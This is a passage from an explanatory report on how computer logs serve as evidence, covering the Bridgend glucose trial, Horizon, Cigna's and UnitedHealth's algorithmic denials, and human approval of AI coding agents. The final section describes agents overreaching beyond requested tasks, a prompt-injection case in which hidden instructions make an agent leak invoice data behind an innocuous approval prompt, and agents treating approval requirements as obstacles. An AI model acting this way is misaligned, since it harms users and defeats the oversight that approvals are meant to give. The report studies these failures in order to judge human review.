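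The prosecution could still have relied on the meters, which both experts thought were probably reliable. But each meter stored only about 2,000 readings, though some had performed nearly 5,000 tests. The prosecution offered no further evidence, and the judge directed the jury to find the nurses not guilty, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Computers make mistakes, lose data and mangle things*.

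Three other nurses had pleaded guilty, and courts later sentenced some to community service and some to prison. Their pleas are some evidence that a few readings were invented, but weaker evidence than guilty pleas usually are if the nurses' lawyers believed, as the police did, that the database was complete.

### From a missing record to an invented test

The prosecution argued that the database would contain every test a nurse did. It did not contain these tests, so the prosecution concluded that the nurses had not done them. That conclusion follows only if the database recorded every test without exception, and to establish this the prosecution had to prove each of the following.

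| Step | What could break it at Bridgend |
|---|---|
| The meter saved the result | Removing the test strip too early could shut the meter down before it saved a reading |
| The result left the meter | Nobody had docked the meter, or the upload had failed |
| The system accepted the result | A double scan or a new network address could send it to the reject folder |
| The result stayed where the system put it | The reject folder had lost data, and an engineer had moved results without keeping notes |
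| The search covered every place the result could be | Police had not seized every meter used on the ward |

A single break would make an honest nurse's test disappear. The defence didn't have to prove which break had occurred, because the prosecution had to rule them all out.

A missing result can still be evidence, but its strength depends on how often the system loses real results. Suppose nurses write down 10,000 readings and invent 1% of them, or 100. If the system loses 5% of the 9,900 real results, 495 real readings will have no match, so only 100 of the 595 unmatched readings, about 17%, are invented. If the system loses only 0.1% of real results, about ten real readings will have no match, and about 91% of the unmatched readings are invented.

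In general, if f is the share of readings that nurses invent and l is the share of real results that the system loses, the share of unmatched readings that are inventions is

f / (f + (1 − f)l)

The police could count unmatched readings precisely, but they could not work out f or l from that count. An intact reject folder might have helped them estimate l. If the folder covered the same period as the 130,978 glucose readings in the export, the system rejected at least one test in eight. Rejected tests are not lost as long as someone keeps them, but anyone who deleted part of the folder could have erased the records of many genuine tests.

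Several missing results count as separate pieces of evidence against a nurse only if the losses are independent. With a 5% loss rate, the chance of losing three particular results by accident would then be 1 in 8,000. If the nurse took all three readings on one meter and a single failed upload lost them together, the chance is closer to 1 in 20. A long list of unmatched readings is therefore much more convincing if they come from different days, meters and docks. The same applies when a reviewer's approvals are missing from an AI agent's log.

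The hospital nevertheless used the database again in a disciplinary hearing against one nurse. By Thimbleby's account, it argued that such hearings have a lower burden of proof than criminal trials. They do, but an unmatched reading with a 17% chance of being an invention would not meet even a more-likely-than-not test. The hospital would have needed a much lower loss rate, or other evidence against the nurse. (Thimbleby sent the hearing a passage that he attributed to the judge. Part of it was the judge's summary of the defence's argument, although the judge's own conclusion was similar.)

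Gaps in the record mainly hurt patients in the disputes over lost and withheld logs, such as *Vargas* and *Harms*, but at Bridgend they hurt staff. People noticed the gaps only because the hospital also had paper notes. Thimbleby points out that a paperless hospital would have had no discrepancy and no trial, but the database would have kept losing results.

It would have helped if the hospital had switched on features that tied every test to a patient, and Crowther found it striking that it hadn't. Thimbleby also criticizes the meters' design because they did not wait for the database to confirm that it had received a result. With numbered tests and a receipt for each one, investigators could have seen that number 412 was missing. They would have known that something had happened, even if they could not tell what the reading was.

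### A certified record system with an allegedly inaccurate log

The Bridgend data went wrong in one hospital, but a fault in a widely used product could affect the logs of thousands of practices. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American makers of health record software, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government's complaint alleged that the software "did not accurately record user actions in an audit log" and sometimes did not reliably record imaging orders or check for drug interactions.

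The software was still federally certified. Doctors could receive government payments for using certified records. To get certified, a company had to attest that its product met the criteria and then pass tests by an accredited body. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had hidden its failures from that body. In the clearest example, the software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the company had allegedly typed in only the 16 codes that the test required. That example concerned drug codes, and the department did not explain in its announcement how the audit log passed. A tester who performs a few standard actions and finds them all in the log could easily miss a fault that affects other actions.

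The company settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the Justice Department described the claims as "allegations only", with no determination of liability, according to RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks Not the First EHR Vendor Nabbed by the Feds*. Even so, three founders shared liability for nearly all of the money, and the company had to pay for an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls for five years. The case began with a whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City. He received about $30 million.

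A malpractice lawyer would need to know which actions the log got wrong. If it failed to record some views, a doctor who had read a result might appear to have ignored it. If it recorded the wrong user, a colleague might get the blame. A practice could produce such a log in good faith and swear that it was complete, because its staff would have no reason to suspect the software.

Certification has become weaker evidence since then, because developers now only have to attest that their logs meet the criterion. But a false attestation can still give the government grounds to sue. That is one reason it matters that the audit log criterion apparently survived the cuts of October 2026. Without it, vendors would make no attestation about their logs that the government could sue over.

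### The presumption that computers work

English law once required anyone offering a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in a 1999 law that took effect the following year. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the machine was reliable.

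The change came as the Post Office was installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran it, and it brought many of the prosecutions itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by legislation in 2024.

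The presumption was one of several causes. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about faults, and some defendants pleaded guilty to avoid a more serious charge. The presumption made poor disclosure more damaging because a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon worked, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Patients in Manhattan face a similar problem when they must show what is wrong with a chart before they can see its log.

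The Bridgend defence overcame this circular problem with the help of a computer scientist, a cooperative opposing expert and a folder that emerged during the trial. Crowther's ruling does not discuss the presumption, but it does mention hundreds of hours of work by experts, investigators and lawyers, which few defendants could pay for. Wales247 describes a later booklet, *Patient Safety – stories for a digital world*, that covers Horizon alongside computer problems in the health service.

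In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed that April. Section 69 was a burden in routine cases, and a manager who sincerely trusted Horizon could have certified that it was working, so bringing the section back would not be an obvious improvement. A more useful rule would require the party relying on computer evidence to disclose the system's known faults, failed transfers and manual corrections at the start. At Bridgend, that would have meant handing over the reject folder, explaining what it was, and asking Reece what he had done while he might still have remembered.

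### Would Rule 707 reach a log?

Federal judges in the United States have been considering a new rule for machine evidence, Rule 707. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness. Such evidence would have had to meet Rule 702's reliability standards for experts if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. An early draft, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempted "basic scientific instruments", and "basic" was later changed to "simple".

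Critics thought this much too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that "machine-generated", read literally, covers even a computer printout. That is true, but the second condition would have excluded most audit trail entries from the rule. A receptionist who saw a doctor open a chart at 6:56 could say so in court without being an expert, so a log entry recording the same thing would not need to meet Rule 702.

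The committee that drafts the evidence rules received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and rewrote it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new draft applies only to "a product of artificial intelligence", meaning output from a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. According to the minutes, the new wording makes clear that the rule does not cover things like emails and data extracted from phones.

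The current draft would therefore not cover simple logs, only AI conclusions of the kind an expert might give. A federal defender said that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool's opinion about patterns in those contents should face a reliability test. By the same reasoning, the rule would not cover an audit trail showing that a doctor had a result open for nine seconds, but it probably would cover an AI program's conclusion, from thousands of such entries, that the doctor had not read the result. If an agent's log contained both time stamps and a model's written judgment that a prescription was safe, the rule could cover the judgment but not the time stamps.

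Under the draft rule's explanatory note, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can audit its output. Those are the right questions to ask about the Bridgend database, but the rule would not cover it because it involved no AI. Lawyers would have to use existing rules such as Rule 803(7), which allows the absence of an entry from regularly kept business records as evidence that something did not happen, unless the opponent shows that the records are untrustworthy. Like the English presumption, this leaves the person challenging the record to find the fault.

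Another is Rule 901(b)(9), which covers authenticating a computer's output. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a suggestion to abolish the rule on the ground that it confuses authenticity with reliability. A memo to the committee warned that abolishing it could have unintended consequences for simple machine evidence.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which would apply to any item fabricated with generative AI, including documents. A challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule might help against a log invented with a chatbot, but it would not help against a real log that an engineer had edited.

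Neither rule is close to taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body also declined to act on Rule 707 in June 2026. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. If they revive it, Rule 707 would probably still take years. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

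## Cigna and UnitedHealth: doctors' sign-offs on computer-assisted denials

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had too little vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it said the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In March 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

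The signature implied that a doctor had considered the claim, much as a signature on an AI-drafted note implies that a doctor has read it. Even without van Terheyden's file, there is reason to doubt that a doctor considered each claim, because 60,000 denials leave very little time for each.

### How PxDx works

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), uses a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each test or treatment. If the codes on a claim match the list, the system approves the claim automatically, as a ProPublica reporter explained to PBS. If they don't match, it sends the claim to a medical director for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches, without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

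In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI model, but that has no bearing on whether a doctor reviewed the claims.

The system made small claims worth denying. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying the claim was often cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review could have cost more than that, so the saving probably depended on doctors spending very little time on each claim.

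Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid for it. His case doesn't show how often PxDx led to wrong denials, and appeals in general wouldn't show it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

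### What an average of 1.2 seconds can show

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents. One was a spreadsheet that listed the medical directors and, in a column headed "PxDx", the number of cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said the numbers in that column were denials. Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard like this every month.

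ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time. If timing started only when a doctor opened the sign-off screen, it would have missed any earlier reading. If it continued while the doctor was away from the screen, the true average would be even lower.

The average also doesn't mean that each claim got 1.2 seconds. A doctor who studied one claim for a minute and then instantly signed the other 49 in the batch would produce the same average. But an average does limit how many claims could have had a longer look. If a proper review takes at least T seconds and the average is m, the share of claims that got a proper review is at most

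m / T

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the 300,000 claims (6,000), and five minutes on at most 0.4% (1,200).

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarized its case, Cigna said discovery would show that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate, but it did not give a different figure. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial.

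### Counting the hours

The number of denials is useful evidence even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong. The table below assumes that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Hours needed for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | About 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | About 78 |

The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to the scorecard. A doctor working full time on nothing else would have had less than 10 seconds for each claim, and one working day and night for all 59 days would have had only 42 seconds. If the count is right and only one person used that name, the doctor cannot have spent a minute on every claim.

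The same method works for a group. If D doctors each work H hours, they can complete at most DH/t reviews that take at least t hours each. If they denied N claims, at least N − DH/t of those claims got less than t hours of review.

ProPublica published totals for three doctors, who together denied more than 264,000 claims in the two months. In their combined 960 working hours, they could have reviewed 11,520 claims for five minutes each. More than 250,000 claims therefore didn't get a five-minute review from the doctor who denied them. This calculation can refute a statement that every claim got such a review, though it can't identify the claims that didn't. Unlike the averages for ignored warnings, it doesn't assume that a particular doctor was typical.

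Cigna could reply that its doctors didn't need five minutes. If 50 claims are for the same test and none lists a qualifying diagnosis, a doctor who knows the policy might confirm this at a glance. That may be a reasonable way to apply a simple rule, but the doctor would be checking a list of codes without considering each patient individually. Whether this is enough depends on what Cigna promised and what the law requires.

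### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that Cigna used PxDx to decide instead. The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd generally had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

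Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd disagreed because, in his view, the plan's plain language did not let Cigna leave the decision to software and have a doctor push the button. Three patients could therefore continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Two could continue with one under California's unfair competition law, based on a state rule that only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. On that claim, Drozd reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

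The patients' claim for unpaid benefits failed because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to coverage, and they chose not to amend that claim. They might therefore prove that no doctor really reviewed their insurance claims, and win an order changing Cigna's process, without showing that Cigna should have paid their bills.

Three patients, including Kisting-Leung, lost their legal claims about PxDx because Cigna had no PxDx denial letters for them. A Cigna medical officer swore that there were none, and that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter to the patient and the provider. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of it. Drozd concluded that PxDx had not reviewed their insurance claims. As with the missing glucose tests at Bridgend, this conclusion is only as reliable as the system that was supposed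 to produce the record, and the evidence that the system always worked came from Cigna, whose conduct was in dispute.

Another patient, Randall Rentsch, said in his complaint that he had received a denial letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. Drozd ruled that Rentsch's unfair competition claim was therefore too late. About a month later, Cigna denied in its answer that it had sent him a letter on or around the date he gave.

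The case has since moved to discovery. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the lawyers were sharing depositions with a similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. Under the proposed schedule, the patients would have until October 29, 2026, to ask the court to certify a class. The court had set the trial for November 2027.

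### nH Predict and the doctors at naviHealth

UnitedHealth's software deals with more expensive care, the weeks of nursing or rehabilitation that some patients need in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans. Through these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. naviHealth's nH Predict software forecasts what care a patient will need and for how long. In 2024, naviHealth changed its name to Home & Community Care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

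In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two dead patients allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. UnitedHealth denies this. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it calls nH Predict a tool for planning care and says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator cannot decide whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. UnitedHealth says they review each patient's clinical information individually.

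UnitedHealth's account is consistent with these staffing figures. If each of the 122 doctors works 1,800 hours a year, together they could do about 440,000 half-hour reviews a year. To show that the doctors couldn't have spent half an hour on each case, the patients would need evidence that the doctors handled more than that many cases a year. The patients would also have to count cases from other insurers, because naviHealth works for UnitedHealth's competitors too.

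A doctor can spend half an hour on a case and still defer to nH Predict's forecast of when care will end. The patients' lawyers could compare the forecast date with the date UnitedHealth stopped paying, but a close match could mean either that doctors deferred to the forecasts or that the forecasts were accurate. Cases where the patient got worse after the forecast would be more useful. If the doctors usually extended payment in those cases, they were probably considering the patient's condition. If they rarely changed the original date, they were probably following the forecast.

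*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes social media posts claiming that the AI has a 90% error rate. The complaint alleges only that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so even if that allegation is true, the error rate for all denials could be much lower.

### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

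In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the patients could try to prove that the company broke this promise. As in *Baker*, a court could judge the company by its own description of its safeguard, which here appeared in coverage documents instead of a commercial.

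UnitedHealth then asked for discovery in two stages, starting with whether it had used nH Predict instead of doctors for the patients named in the lawsuit. The court refused that September, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The refusal mattered because a few patients' files may not show a pattern that exists across thousands.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, decided what UnitedHealth had to produce.

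| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The software | How it works, its goals, who developed it, and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions | Source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
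| Oversight | Records of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Money | Projected savings on this type of care from buying naviHealth | The company's general revenue and profits |

The evaluations of coordinators may be more revealing than the software. If naviHealth rated coordinators on how closely patients' stays matched the forecasts, they would have had a reason to follow the forecasts regardless of official policy. The lawyers also don't need the source code to compare forecasts with decisions, provided they can get the stored forecasts.

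UnitedHealth must also produce some documents from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. The court cited a US Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the change. That could have happened because software replaced doctors' judgment, or because naviHealth's doctors applied the coverage rules more strictly. The older documents may help show which explanation is right.

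UnitedHealth had identified only the medical directors who reviewed the named patients' claims. The court held that this was not enough, though it accepted that thousands of employees had been involved in similar decisions. By August the parties were arguing over a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). Neither insurer had gone to trial.

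### Laws that require a clinician to decide

The California rule in the Cigna case is older than the current concern about AI. It says that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that ERISA overrides the unfair competition claim based on it. Drozd rejected this because the rule regulates insurance, which ERISA leaves to the states. (ERISA generally does protect plans from state insurance laws if the employer pays the claims itself, so many workers may not benefit.)

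California added more detail in SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, after the denials in the lawsuit. Under the law, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make the decision and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgment.

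In 2024, the federal Medicare agency told Medicare Advantage insurers that they can use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but cannot end the care based on the prediction alone.

An insurer would need several kinds of record to show that it had complied with a law like SB 1120.

| Requirement | Useful record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified professional decided | Account name, licence and time of the decision | Someone else may have used the account |
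| They considered the patient's history | Log entries for the documents they opened first | They may have opened documents without reading them |
| They considered individual circumstances | A written reason that cites facts about this patient | Software can write one |
| The software did not decide | How often professionals rejected its proposed denials | A low rate may mean that the proposals were good |

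According to Cigna, the doctors using PxDx looked at codes, a policy and basic information from the claim. A log of that process might contain no entry for opening a patient's medical file, because the process didn't require doctors to open it. If SB 1120 applied, Cigna would have to argue that the claim form told the doctor enough about the patient. That argument might be plausible for some routine tests, but it would be hard to make for van Terheyden's, since the outside reviewer who approved his test had read his medical record.

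As with AI-drafted notes, a random sample would be better evidence. Independent doctors could review a sample of the software's proposed denials, using the full files, and count how many of the wrong ones the insurer's doctors had rejected.

### How an insurer could make the figures look better

After the publicity about 1.2-second reviews, an insurer might require its doctors to keep each claim open for at least a minute. The log would then show at least a minute of review for every claim, even if the doctors answered email while they waited. But genuine reviews vary in length, so thousands of decisions at 61 or 62 seconds would suggest that doctors were waiting for a button to become active. A doctor could also leave 20 claims open at once, so lawyers should add up the review time logged under each name. A doctor with 60 hours logged in one day could not have spent all of them reading.

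A quota limits in advance how long doctors can spend on claims. A doctor who must decide 60 claims an hour has an average of one minute for each, even if the training manual calls for careful review. A written quota could be better evidence than the log because it is harder to blame on one hurried doctor. Cigna's monthly scorecards show that it counted its doctors' PxDx cases, but not that it set a quota. An insurer could also require doctors to reject a certain share of the software's proposed denials, such as 2%. Doctors could meet that quota by approving a few inexpensive claims at random, so lawyers would need to check whether the approved claims were the ones that should have been approved.

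The names on the denials can also be misleading. If several employees signed under one doctor's name, that doctor's total would look impossible even if each employee had worked carefully, though the insurer would then have to explain who made the decisions. An insurer could also spread its denials over many names. If it divided 300,000 denials among 100 doctors, each would have 3,000 in two months, or more than six minutes per claim for someone working full time. That pace would look reasonable even if one clerk had signed every denial. Payroll records could show whether the insurer had paid the doctors for those hours, and login records might show 100 accounts signing from the same computer.

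## Approving an AI agent's actions: what the clicks show

People who supervise an AI agent usually approve its actions one at a time, not in batches like the Cigna denials. But an agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and as with a signature on a note, a click doesn't prove that the person read the request. Most of the evidence about these approvals comes from programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which run commands and change files on a user's computer.

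### Four kinds of approval

In the simplest setup, the harness requires the user's approval before each action that could do damage. People soon tire of approving every action, so they can also allow a type of action for the rest of the session, as OpenAI (2026) explains for Codex. Users and administrators can write rules in advance, for example to allow a command that lists files and block one that deletes them.

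The last option is to let another AI model decide. In Claude Code's auto mode, file searches and edits inside the project run unchecked, and a separate model judges riskier actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that replaces the person when Codex needs approval to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. OpenAI keeps the two agents separate because the one doing the task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle.

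Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If a small company had told its customers that "an engineer approves every command," that statement could have become false by September without anyone there changing a setting.

The documentation from Anthropic explains how Claude Code labels each approval when a person is using it interactively.

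| Source of the approval | Label in the log | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| The person clicks "yes" | user_temporary | The same label can mean that the person allowed file edits for the whole session |
| The person clicks "yes, and don't ask again" | user_permanent | Only this click gets the label, and later actions it allows get "config" |
| A rule written in advance | config | The entry doesn't identify the rule |
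| Automatic approval | config | It looks like approval under a rule, unless the reader checks which mode was on |

The labels work differently when a company builds Claude Code into its own software. In those sessions, later actions under a "don't ask again" choice are also labeled user_permanent, so one click could produce hundreds of entries that seem to show a person's approval. A lawyer would need to know which kind of session produced the log before counting approvals.

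The exported log also leaves out which command the person approved unless an administrator turns on that detail. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a similar default for Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Claude Code can record how long it waited for the person's answer, but only in a trace that is off by default.

### An experiment with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The participants, who did not work in software, each followed an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven overreached, going beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant tried to call the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old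 timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, and announce the trip publicly.

One group of participants decided on every action. In a second group, a model had already allowed eight necessary actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

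| | Asked each time | Partly automatic | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Shown to the participant | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved when shown | 96 (40%) | 142 (46%) | 133 (67%) |
| Carried out in the end | 96 (40%) | 142 (46%) | 148 (60%) |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so the rules decided little in advance. They then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

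Yan does not claim that writing rules caused the 67% approval rate. That figure covers only the actions referred to participants under their own rules. Someone who had banned the assistant from reading private information never saw a prompt about private messages, so they couldn't lower the rate by refusing it. The last row of the table avoids this problem because it includes every overreaching action, and the group with rules still let more through. But the designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people approved more.

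Yan received 121 complete submissions and excluded eight under preregistered criteria based on how long people took and how they answered the survey. The software at first assigned people to groups at random, but Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, which was short of participants. The result was similar without these later recruits. Only 16 people then remained in the group with rules, and they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those asked each time (95% confidence interval 10 to 40).

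Thirty of the 34 people who were asked each time approved the call to the airport, which was unrequested but probably harmless, so the 40% figure is not a rate of missed dangers. Excluding that call, they approved 32%. The money and messages were also imaginary, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own.

Some approvals conflicted with what participants had said they wanted. Before the task, they answered questions about similar actions. In the group with rules, 56 prompts concerned overreaching actions that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details. A log of their clicks would include the 24 approvals but not the earlier objections.

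People asked for approval each time spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is enough to read a short description. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so a reviewer's sincere testimony that they were in control would be weak evidence that the review worked.

### Harm that the prompt doesn't show

A careful user can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

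This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one design and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
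| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the consequence summarized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people took about twice as long to decide. The summary's extra benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, and people approved seven of 30 of these with either design.

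Real reviewers would probably do worse than these volunteers, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. A reviewer who sees a harmful request once a month has less reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues did not test this.

Given these results, if a log records only that a manager approved sending report.csv, a court shouldn't conclude that the manager approved sending raw invoice data. To show that, the organisation would need to have saved the prompt as the manager saw it. A company that gives its reviewers only short descriptions could produce an accurate log of thousands of approvals by people who had no way to judge the requests.

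The problem also occurs outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that might let them. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 reports the approval was automatic, for instance because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which allows everything. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, and a few reports involved both problems. One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

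These reports show that serious damage can occur even when there is a record of approval and nobody has lied. They can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people rarely post about harmful commands they noticed and refused.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company's earlier article on auto mode put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. This habit of approving requests unread after seeing too many is called approval fatigue, and it resembles clinicians' alert fatigue. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts bypassed.

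Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

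Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the person may have been tired or facing a deadline. If a harness turned someone's habitual clicks into a standing rule, the log could later make that rule look like the person's deliberate choice when it wasn't.

Still, like an override rate, an approval rate alone can't show whether people are reviewing well. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. Reviewers approve all 980 harmless requests and 40% of the harmful ones. The log then holds 988 approvals, and the eight harmful ones look like the other 980.

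The overall approval rate is 98.8%. If the reviewers had caught every harmful request, it would have been 98%, and if they had caught none, it would have been 100%. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, a is the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve and b is the share of harmless requests they approve, the overall approval rate is

ha + (1 − h)b

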